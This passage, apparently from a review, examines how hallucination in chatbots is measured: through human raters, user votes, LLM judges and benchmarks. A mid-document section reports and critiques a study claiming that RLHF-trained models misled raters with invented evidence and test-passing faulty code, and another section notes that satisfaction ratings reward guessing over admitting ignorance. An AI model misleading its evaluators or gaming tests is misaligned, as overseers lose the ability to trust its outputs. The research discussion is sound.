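The order of the questions also affects the ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the workers who checked for errors then gave an overall quality score. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores from people who rated only quality. Looking for errors first may have made them notice more faults or made the listed faults seem more important.

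Similar effects appear in other kinds of rating. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, they labeled 41.3% of the tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. When the questions were on separate screens, the results differed significantly and depended on which question came first. In one order, the figures were 39.3% for hate speech and 33.8% for offensive language.

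A study can use stages to withhold information until raters need it. AIS raters decide what a reply means before they see the document, and DIALFORK's volunteers scored each conversation before reading the description of a hidden instruction. ABC-Eval's pilots also suggest limiting each stage to a few related labels. But the order of the stages can affect the answers, so researchers should vary it or at least keep it the same for every system they compare.

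Researchers can test any of these designs with planted replies whose properties conflict. For the question about when the museum opened, one reply could give a true but irrelevant fact about its café, and another could confidently state the wrong year. Agreement between raters can't replace this test. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about as well on texts whose scores for different properties diverged as on other texts, and took this as a sign that a halo effect was unlikely. But raters will also agree if a confident tone leads them all to the same wrong rating.

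## Do users notice false replies, and do their preferences reward true ones?

The crowdworkers who checked replies for errors at least knew to look for them, while someone who asks a chatbot how to water a plant usually isn't looking for errors. But companies also learn from the replies that users choose, and those choices favor true replies only if users notice false ones and mind that they're false.

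### One reply and thirty seconds

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US users of generative AI one screenshot each of a question and a chatbot's reply. The question was about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and some people saw a correct reply while others saw a wrong one. After at least 30 seconds, they rated how accurate the reply seemed, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

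The wrong replies contained serious mistakes. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, although the soil should dry out between waterings. Another multiplied force by mass to find acceleration, which gave 8 meters per second squared instead of 2. A third gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and the maximum as 7,400 mg a day instead of 2,400 mg.

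Correct replies received an average rating of 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a gap of 0.161 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a person who saw a correct reply would give a higher rating than a person who saw an incorrect one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if correctness had no effect on ratings.

People rated the medical replies lower than the others. But among those who saw some indicator of the chatbot's confidence, the gap in ratings between right and wrong replies did not differ significantly by topic. They seem to have doubted medical replies in general without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

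The confidence indicators were labels, percentages (85% or 30%) or phrases in the reply, and Warren and colleagues assigned them regardless of whether the reply was right. Marking replies with high rather than low confidence raised their average rating from 3.62 to 3.77. In the same group, being right rather than wrong raised the average rating from 3.618 to 3.773. The two effects did not interact significantly, so they can roughly be added. A wrong reply marked as confident and a right reply marked as doubtful would then both score about 3.7.

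People then learned whether the reply was correct. Before they did, its correctness had barely affected how much they trusted the chatbot (d = 0.084), but afterwards it had a very large effect (d = 1.935). Most people who had seen a confidence indicator had apparently assumed the reply was right, since their trust fell by 1.42 points on average when it turned out to be wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it turned out to be right.

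The jump suggests that people care about accuracy but hadn't noticed the errors. Some of it may come from the wording, because telling people at the start of a question that the chatbot was incorrect more or less encourages them to give a lower score.

The experiment compared only three pairs of answers, and each person judged one static screenshot with nothing to decide or lose. The gap could be much larger on a topic that more people know well. The experiment tested whether people notice an error at first sight, and people who act on a reply may read it more carefully.

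Users may also overestimate their ability to spot errors. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. In the same survey, 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate replies in the previous 30 days, but that figure leaves out users who saw errors without noticing them.

In interviews, eight users also differed over what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the reply was true, and others as the share of the reply that came from its source. The museum reply "1974" is faithful to the leaflet but false, so its percentage should be low under the first interpretation and high under the second.

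### Eighteen replies in a row

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people can do considerably better. In February 2026, 599 US adults each judged 18 replies to general questions on topics such as health, law and geography. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false version of each answer, and each person saw only one version. To create the false versions, which they call hallucinations, the researchers gave the model the true reply and told it to change something important while staying believable. In one false reply, for instance, the model wrote that US lawyers may bend the truth to protect a client.

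Four of the five groups also received two or four refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question", with or without a short reason. People rated accuracy and satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Group | Accuracy, true replies | Accuracy, false replies | Satisfaction, true replies | Satisfaction, false replies | Satisfaction, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.78 | 2.97 | None shown |
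| Two refusals, no reason | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

The accuracy gap is about 0.8 points, more than five times the gap in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The instructions probably account for part of the difference, because they presented the study as a test of how well users judge accuracy. People also had 18 replies to compare, and half of the answers they saw were false. In everyday use, people get no such warning and see a lower proportion of false answers. The questions may also have been easier.

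Even with these advantages, people gave the false replies an average just above 3, the middle of the scale. That could mean that most people were unsure, or that some saw through a reply while others believed it. People who strongly dislike uncertainty told the two kinds apart less well, with a gap of 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for those who dislike it least. (The groups here are one standard deviation above and below the average.)

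These falsehoods were planted in two-sentence replies. Errors that a chatbot makes on its own in a long, otherwise sound answer may be harder to find.

### A false answer beats an honest refusal

Raters were more satisfied with true replies than false ones, by roughly the same margin as in their accuracy ratings. They also preferred false replies to refusals, by a much larger margin. Giving a short reason, such as "I found conflicting information", improved the ratings of refusals when refusals were rare, but even then refusals scored 1.91, compared with 2.99 for false replies.

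Suppose a developer trained a model to maximize these satisfaction ratings. When the model didn't know the answer to a question, a guess would score about 3.8 if right and about 3.0 if wrong, while a refusal would score at most 1.9. Guessing would score higher however unlikely it was to be right, so the model would learn never to say it didn't know.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with false replies "despite recognizing hallucinations as less accurate". The averages support this, but they don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a falsehood. People who believed a false reply had good reason to be satisfied with it. To test whether people preferred replies they knew were false, the researchers would need to compare satisfaction with refusals and satisfaction with only those replies that the same person had judged false.

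The penalty for refusing also depends on when people give their ratings. After all 18 replies, people rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five groups did not differ significantly, though people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. A developer would therefore see a large penalty for refusing in ratings of individual replies, but might see hardly any in ratings collected at the end of a session.

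The system's refusals also didn't lead people to rate its other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

### Asking for truth, choosing something else

When asked, users say they want the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 people's descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, from the PRISM dataset. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, and no other value came up in more than 23%.

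People meant different things by factuality. Many wrote only "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the chatbot always to cite its sources, which is a request for attribution, and others wanted the consensus of experts or facts that "people don't like". The same reply could therefore satisfy one person and not another, even if they agreed on what it said.

The same dataset includes conversations in which people chose between replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random 50 of these conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 replies contained factual claims. Nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

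The errors were mostly the kind readers overlook, such as figures that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. Some were false statistics that even reputable reference works repeat. Two concerned health, one of them an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the US.

With 12 replies, the share containing errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and the chatbots are several generations old. The two bad choices are even harder to interpret because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many users faced options that differed in accuracy, so two could be most of them or a small minority. The users who made these choices may also have noticed the mistakes but valued something else in the reply.

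The more useful result may be that facts rarely came up. Most people wanted recommendations, emotional support or a discussion of politics or morals. Preferring a reply in a conversation like that is almost no evidence of its truth, and a developer who pools all the choices will mix a few that depend on facts with many that don't.

### What votes reward in a chatbot that searches

Chatbots that search the web should be a better test, since people use them to find information. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public site where two anonymous chatbots with web search answered the same question and the user could vote for the better reply. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. Even on this site, only 19.3% of the requests were for a simple fact.

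To find out what went with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. In its usual form, the probability that reply A beats reply B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B + β*x*))

where *s*A and *s*B are the strengths of the two chatbots, *x* is the difference between the replies on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. Differences in length had a β of 0.334 and differences in the number of citations had one of 0.209. Users tended to choose longer replies with more links.

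Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to split the replies in about 800 conversations into claims and check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. In their statistical model, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by 1.34 (β = 0.29), and the same advantage in irrelevant citations multiplied them by 1.31 (β = 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

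Miroyan and colleagues infer that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. This is a natural reading, since few people probably open every link before voting, but the analysis is correlational, as they acknowledge. Replies with many irrelevant citations may also contain more information, and users may have voted for that. The result is also about whether citations support a reply's claims, not whether the claims are true, so users who ignored bad links weren't necessarily choosing false replies.

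Some votes fit the idea that users reward good information. When one model answered without web search, it lost to the searching models by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and its disadvantage was clearest on requests for facts. On a companion site for general chat, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version of itself that could search, and hid the links. Users still preferred the searching version for factual questions, so they can't have been counting citations. Nobody checked which replies were true. Users may have noticed that the searching version's answers were more accurate or more current, or they may have liked the precise dates and figures that Miroyan and colleagues found in them, which impress a reader whether or not they are correct.

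A large number of votes can make up for a weak preference for true replies. If users picked the true reply only 55% of the time, independently of one another, the majority of 1,000 votes would still go to the true reply more than 99% of the time. But this works only if users' errors are random. If the less accurate chatbot wins more votes because it writes longer replies with more links, collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

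Disagreement over quality also limits what the votes can show. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.36. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who asked knows what they wanted. That is a fair defense of the votes as a record of preference but a much weaker defense of them as a record of truth, because facts such as the date of an event don't depend on who asks.

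### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

If preferences reward persuasive errors, training a model on those preferences could teach it to make more such errors. In 2024, an experiment seemed to support this directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people judge the models' output before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

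In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than of factuality, because the passage determines the answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

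| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general preference votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passage questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

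Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the students tried. In one case the raters' error rate reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

A later check has undermined the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original result. Their full post describes problems in all three set-ups, but they tried to replicate only that one, so the other two results are doubtful rather than refuted.

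Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general idea that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Nahar and colleagues' satisfaction ratings show one form that incentive could take, since a model trained on them would be rewarded for guessing. But there is no sound demonstration that ordinary preference training made these models' errors harder to catch.

This criticism applies less to the ratings from before the training, because the reported bugs concern the training. In those earlier ratings, readers with the whole passage in front of them still misjudged more than 40% of the answers.

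### Would more time, knowledge or sources help?

The researchers may have made the task too hard in all these studies. Some evidence suggests that people would do much better if they had longer to think, knew the subject or could check the sources.

Three to five people who read without a time limit supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions, so careful readers could evidently agree on them. But no model was arguing for the wrong option when they read. The amount of time isn't decisive either. Half of Nahar and colleagues' participants finished the entire study in under 17 minutes, less than a minute per reply, and they still told true replies from false ones far better than Warren and colleagues' participants did.

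Users are better at noticing false replies when they know the subject. In one of the PRISM conversations, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. In another, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Strong opinions can thus lead users to reject true replies, and you can't tell from a vote whether it reflects expertise or opinion. People also often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know much about it.

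The evidence that sources help is stronger. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although some still relied on it too much. Their own experiment couldn't test this because participants saw the source icons in a screenshot and couldn't open them. Nahar and colleagues cite work in which warnings and web searches helped people recognize false replies.

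Help of this kind can also make people more suspicious of replies in general. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. That would look like an improvement in a study that counted only the errors people caught.

Outside an experiment, people check replies only if they choose to. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 users, nearly 95% verified replies at least some of the time, but only 14 people always did. One interviewee said they would probably skip the sources if they were in a rush. Opening a source mainly shows people whether the reply is faithful to it, not whether the reply is true.

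## Do automatic scores measure the same property as the human rating they replace?

Careful human checking is slow, so many published hallucination rates come from automatic scores. When a score differs from a human rating, the scoring program may be making mistakes, or it may be measuring a different property well, such as faithfulness when the human raters checked truth. Valjakka and colleagues tried to find out how much of the difference comes from the second cause.

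### One label, two rules

They studied a common kind of test. A language model answers questions that come with stored reference answers, often just a name, a date or a short sentence. A program then compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it hallucinated or not. Valjakka and colleagues define two rules that the program might be applying:

*faith*(*a*, *R*) = 1[∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊭ *c*]

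*fact*(*a*, *R*) = 1[∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊨ ¬*c* or (verifiable(*c*) and not true(*c*))]

The symbols mean the following:

- *a* is the model's answer, *R* is the set of reference answers to the question, and *c* is any one claim in *a*.
- ∃ means "there is at least one".
- The 1 in front of the brackets makes the label 1 (hallucinated) if the statement inside them holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
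- *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, *R* ⊭ *c* that it doesn't, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts the claim.
- verifiable(*c*) means that the claim is specific enough to check, like a date or a name, and true(*c*) that raters judge it correct.

The faithfulness rule flags an answer if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. The factual rule flags an answer only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. The table applies both rules to the question "When did the museum open?", with the correct year, 1976, as the reference answer.

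| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| "1976" | 0 | 0 |
| "1976, and entry is free on Sundays" (true) | 1 | 0 |
| "1976, and entry is free every day" (false) | 1 | 1 |
| "1981" | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when a reply adds true information. This happens often, because chatbots rarely answer in a single word.

The factual rule passes "I'm not sure", and even a vague wrong answer as long as it doesn't contradict the reference. It is also not purely a test of fact, because raters compared each answer with the reference first and looked elsewhere only if that didn't settle the matter. If the reference gave the leaflet's wrong year, 1974, raters would flag "1976" and pass "1974", just as they would under the faithfulness rule.

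### A judge that flagged 297 answers out of 300

The experiment used 300 questions in English. About a third were trivia, a third required combining several facts, and a third invited popular misconceptions. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, for a total of 900 answers. One person labeled all the answers by the factual rule, and these labels served as the standard. A second person labeled 300 of them, and agreement between the two was the kappa of 0.808 mentioned earlier, so people could apply the rule fairly consistently.

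Seven language models then judged the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and included an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt included a note that a claim can be missing from the reference without contradicting it, and that correct extra details are fine.

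GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest judges, gave these labels to Mistral's 300 answers under the faithfulness prompt:

| | Person: hallucinated | Person: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: hallucinated | 153 | 144 | 297 |
| GPT-5.4: not hallucinated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 153 | 147 | 300 |

The two agreed on 153 + 3 = 156 answers, or 52%. The person flagged 51% of the answers and GPT-5.4 flagged 99%, so:

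chance agreement = 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.5098

kappa = (0.52 − 0.5098) / (1 − 0.5098) = 0.021

That is almost exactly the result a judge would get by ignoring the answers. The test of the factual prompt used the same judge, answers and human labels. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers instead of 144 and missed 17 hallucinations instead of none. Agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.619.

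GPT-5.4 was instructed to flag anything the reference didn't support, and a full sentence nearly always contains something a two-word reference doesn't support. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean GPT-5.4 is a bad judge. It may have judged faithfulness very well, but Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for faithfulness to confirm this.

Claude Opus 4.7 received the same two prompts and changed much less:

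| Judge | Answers written by | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama | 0.306 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma | 0.240 | 0.766 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral | 0.693 | 0.706 |

The person had accepted 499 of the 900 answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those and Opus only 84. Opus seems to have judged something close to truth whichever prompt it had. That helps a researcher who wants factual labels but has worded the prompt badly. It could be a fault in a study of faithfulness, where GPT-5.4's literal reading would be the right one. Valjakka and colleagues didn't investigate why the two models differ.

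### Was it the rule or the longer instructions?

The factual prompt was also longer and took the judge through a series of questions, so the improvement might have come from clearer instructions rather than the different rule. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a step-by-step version of the faithfulness prompt, then had a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

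| Rule | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Nearly all the difference in agreement with the human labels came from the definition of hallucination in the prompt. The short factual prompt differs from the short faithfulness prompt mainly in its definition, which includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." Adding steps to the factual prompt barely helped, and adding them to the faithfulness prompt moved the judge further from the human labels, perhaps because it then applied the wrong definition more thoroughly.

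To test the effect of the additions, Valjakka and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the 140 answers that both people had accepted down to the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. Human checkers rejected two of the cuts, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini had wrongly flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%), but it flagged only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%).

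One question asked which city the River Yarra flows through, and the answer named Melbourne but added that it is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer and passed the shortened one. Detectors on FaithBench also lost marks for flagging true additions. But the 32 remaining flags show that additions aren't the only cause of disagreement, since those answers contained little else to flag.

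### Small judges, long answers and shared words

The right rule didn't help every judge. Llama-3-8B got worse at judging Mistral's answers under the factual prompt, with kappa falling from 0.278 to 0.218, because it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. Yet it had correctly handled all six cases in a simple check of whether judges could follow that prompt. One likely reason is that applying the factual rule takes more knowledge. The human raters could look up an added detail, while the prompts gave the judges only the question's reference answer. A small model may be unable to judge whether the detail is true.

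Longer answers were harder for strong judges too. Under the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the person on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers (up to 32 tokens, or word pieces), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. Ninety-six tokens is only about 70 words, which is short for a chatbot reply. The human labels may be part of the problem, since the second person also agreed less with the first on the 258 of 900 answers that the length limit had cut off mid-sentence. But the judges' agreement fell much more than the second person's did.

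Older automatic scores don't use a judge at all. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Several recent papers on detecting hallucinations label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is above 0.3 or 0.5. Take the reference answer "Melbourne" and the reply "The River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne". One of the reply's nine words matches, so precision is 1/9 and recall is 1. In its usual form, which combines the two like F1@K, the score is

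2 × (1/9) × 1 / (1/9 + 1) = 0.2

and the reply counts as a hallucination, although it is correct and adds nothing. Even with cutoffs tuned to these answers, which came out between 0.03 and 0.07, ROUGE-L reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47. A method for detecting hallucinations that does well against such labels may partly be detecting long answers.

A program trained to decide whether one text follows from another agreed even less with the person, with a kappa of at most 0.053 in its standard setting. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers the person had accepted. Like GPT-5.4, it was probably applying the faithfulness rule as intended.

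It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to real conversations, because the questions had short factual answers, the models that answered them were small, and one person did most of the labeling. The size of the gap would surely change with longer replies and better models, but its cause would remain, because true information that a reply adds still counts as an addition.

### The right property, measured badly

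Choosing the right rule doesn't guarantee a good measurement. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 15 models did on FACTS, a set of four automatic tests from Google. One test, Grounding, measures faithfulness. The model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then decide whether the document supports every claim in the reply that needs support.

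Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing several models' ratings with human ratings of 320 replies. The published percentages imply the counts below for the two chosen models. The last row shows the result for a hypothetical judge that accepts every reply.

| Judge | Unfaithful replies caught (of 68) | Faithful replies wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 0.31 |
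| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 0.32 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 |

Both judges were less accurate than a judge that accepted every reply would have been, because most of the replies were faithful. Cheng and colleagues chose the two judges on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful replies, which makes sense for a test meant to find the unfaithful ones. Still, a kappa of about 0.3 is poor, even though the people and the judges were looking for the same property. The table also gives reason to be cautious about uncorrected percentages, such as those for Fan and colleagues' citation judge.

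Errors like these narrow the range of scores. If both judges made them at the same rate for every model, a model that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, and one that strayed in every reply would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the top Grounding score at 74.2%, would be close to the maximum.

But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below that floor. A Grounding score isn't simply the share of faithful replies, because Grounding also fails replies that don't properly answer the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons. That rule stops models from scoring well by saying almost nothing, and it may explain some of the low scores. The judges may also have been harsher on the style of these two models.

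### Does a faithful model also get its facts right?

FACTS reports its tests separately, so its results can show whether the two properties are correlated. The Parametric test asks short factual questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and models must answer without a document or web search. Another automatic judge compares each answer with a human-checked reference answer. The table below counts every answer that was neither correct nor a refusal as wrong, so the wrong answers may include a few that the judge couldn't settle.

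| Model | Grounding score | Parametric: correct | Parametric: declined | Parametric: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
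| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly twice as good as o3 at keeping to a document (Grounding), while o3 was nearly twice as good at recalling facts (Parametric). Across all 15 models, accuracy on the two correlates at about 0.33, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7.

A weak correlation doesn't have to mean that faithfulness and factuality are unrelated abilities, because different tasks and imperfect judges will somewhat weaken the correlation between any two tests. The Parametric and FACTS Search tests both ask factual questions, but Search lets the model search the web, and accuracy scores on the two correlate at only about 0.50.

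Parametric accuracy also doesn't quite measure what most people worry about, which is how often a model says something false. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini declined most of the others, while Grok 4 Fast got most of them wrong. Grok 4 Fast therefore gave about four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini had the smallest share of wrong answers of the 15 models, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers kept only questions that five other models had failed, so none of these rates apply to everyday use.

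A model can also improve on one property while getting worse on the other. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But the Grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, more than sampling error would easily explain. The overall FACTS score, an average of the four tests, still rose from 62.1% to 68.8%, which could have misled someone who wanted a model to summarize contracts.

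### Two faithfulness tests that disagree

In September 2025, the University of Hong Kong published a larger comparison, *Beware AI's Tall Tales*. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 American and Chinese models in Chinese and scored "factual" and "faithful" hallucination separately. The factual score came from questions that asked for information, contained a false fact or rested on a contradictory premise. The faithful score came from tests of whether a model followed its instructions and stayed consistent with the text it was given.

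The full ranking in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives o3 a factual score of 49 and a faithful score of 100, while Grok 4 scores 71 and 80. Their overall scores, roughly the average of the two, are almost the same at 75 and 76. Across all 37 models, the two properties correlate at about 0.63, more strongly than in FACTS. However, the list includes both leading models and quite weak ones, and a weak model tends to do badly at everything.

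All 37 models that HKU Business School tested scored higher on faithfulness than on factuality. The school interprets this as models tending to follow instructions strictly but make up facts. However, the faithfulness tasks may just have been easier. In FACTS, four of the 15 models, including o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher on Parametric, which tests factuality, than on Grounding, which tests faithfulness. Which property models seem worse at therefore depends on how hard each test is.

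Comparing the two studies' faithfulness scores is more worrying. Seven models appear in both:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Hong Kong faithful score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 80 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 96 |

The two models with the worst Grounding scores scored almost perfectly in the Hong Kong study. The studies' factual scores for the same seven models correlate much better, at about 0.7.

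The Hong Kong test's faithful score probably covers too many things to match FACTS Grounding. Formatting errors and missed requirements lower it, as do contradictions of the text, so a model that is very good at following instructions could score highly even if it often adds unsupported claims to long summaries. The tests also differ in language and in strictness, since one unsupported claim fails a whole reply in FACTS. The Hong Kong test may also have been small. Every faithful score is a multiple of four, which would be the case if the test had 25 equally weighted items. Scores of 96 and 100 would then differ by one item.

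Two other well-known leaderboards also measure different things. Vectara, a company that builds search tools, has models summarize documents and reports how often the summaries stray from the source. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs AA-Omniscience, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists as one of the nine parts of its main index. CodingFleet, a blog that compares the two, describes AA-Omniscience as a test of whether a model knows what it doesn't know. The blog reports that Claude Opus 4.7 has a hallucination rate of 12.0% on Vectara's test, which it calls "concerning", and a score of 26.2 on AA-Omniscience, where it counts anything above 25 as excellent. These figures are secondhand, but the pattern is plausible, because a model can be good at declining questions it can't answer and still add things to a summary that aren't in the document.

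News coverage often doesn't make this distinction. The full headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes that model as "the least likely to hallucinate", which could mean that it sticks to the documents it is given, knows more answers or declines more of the questions it would get wrong. Among the 15 models in FACTS, the least likely to hallucinate would be Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first sense, Gemini 3 Pro in the second and GPT-5 mini in the third.
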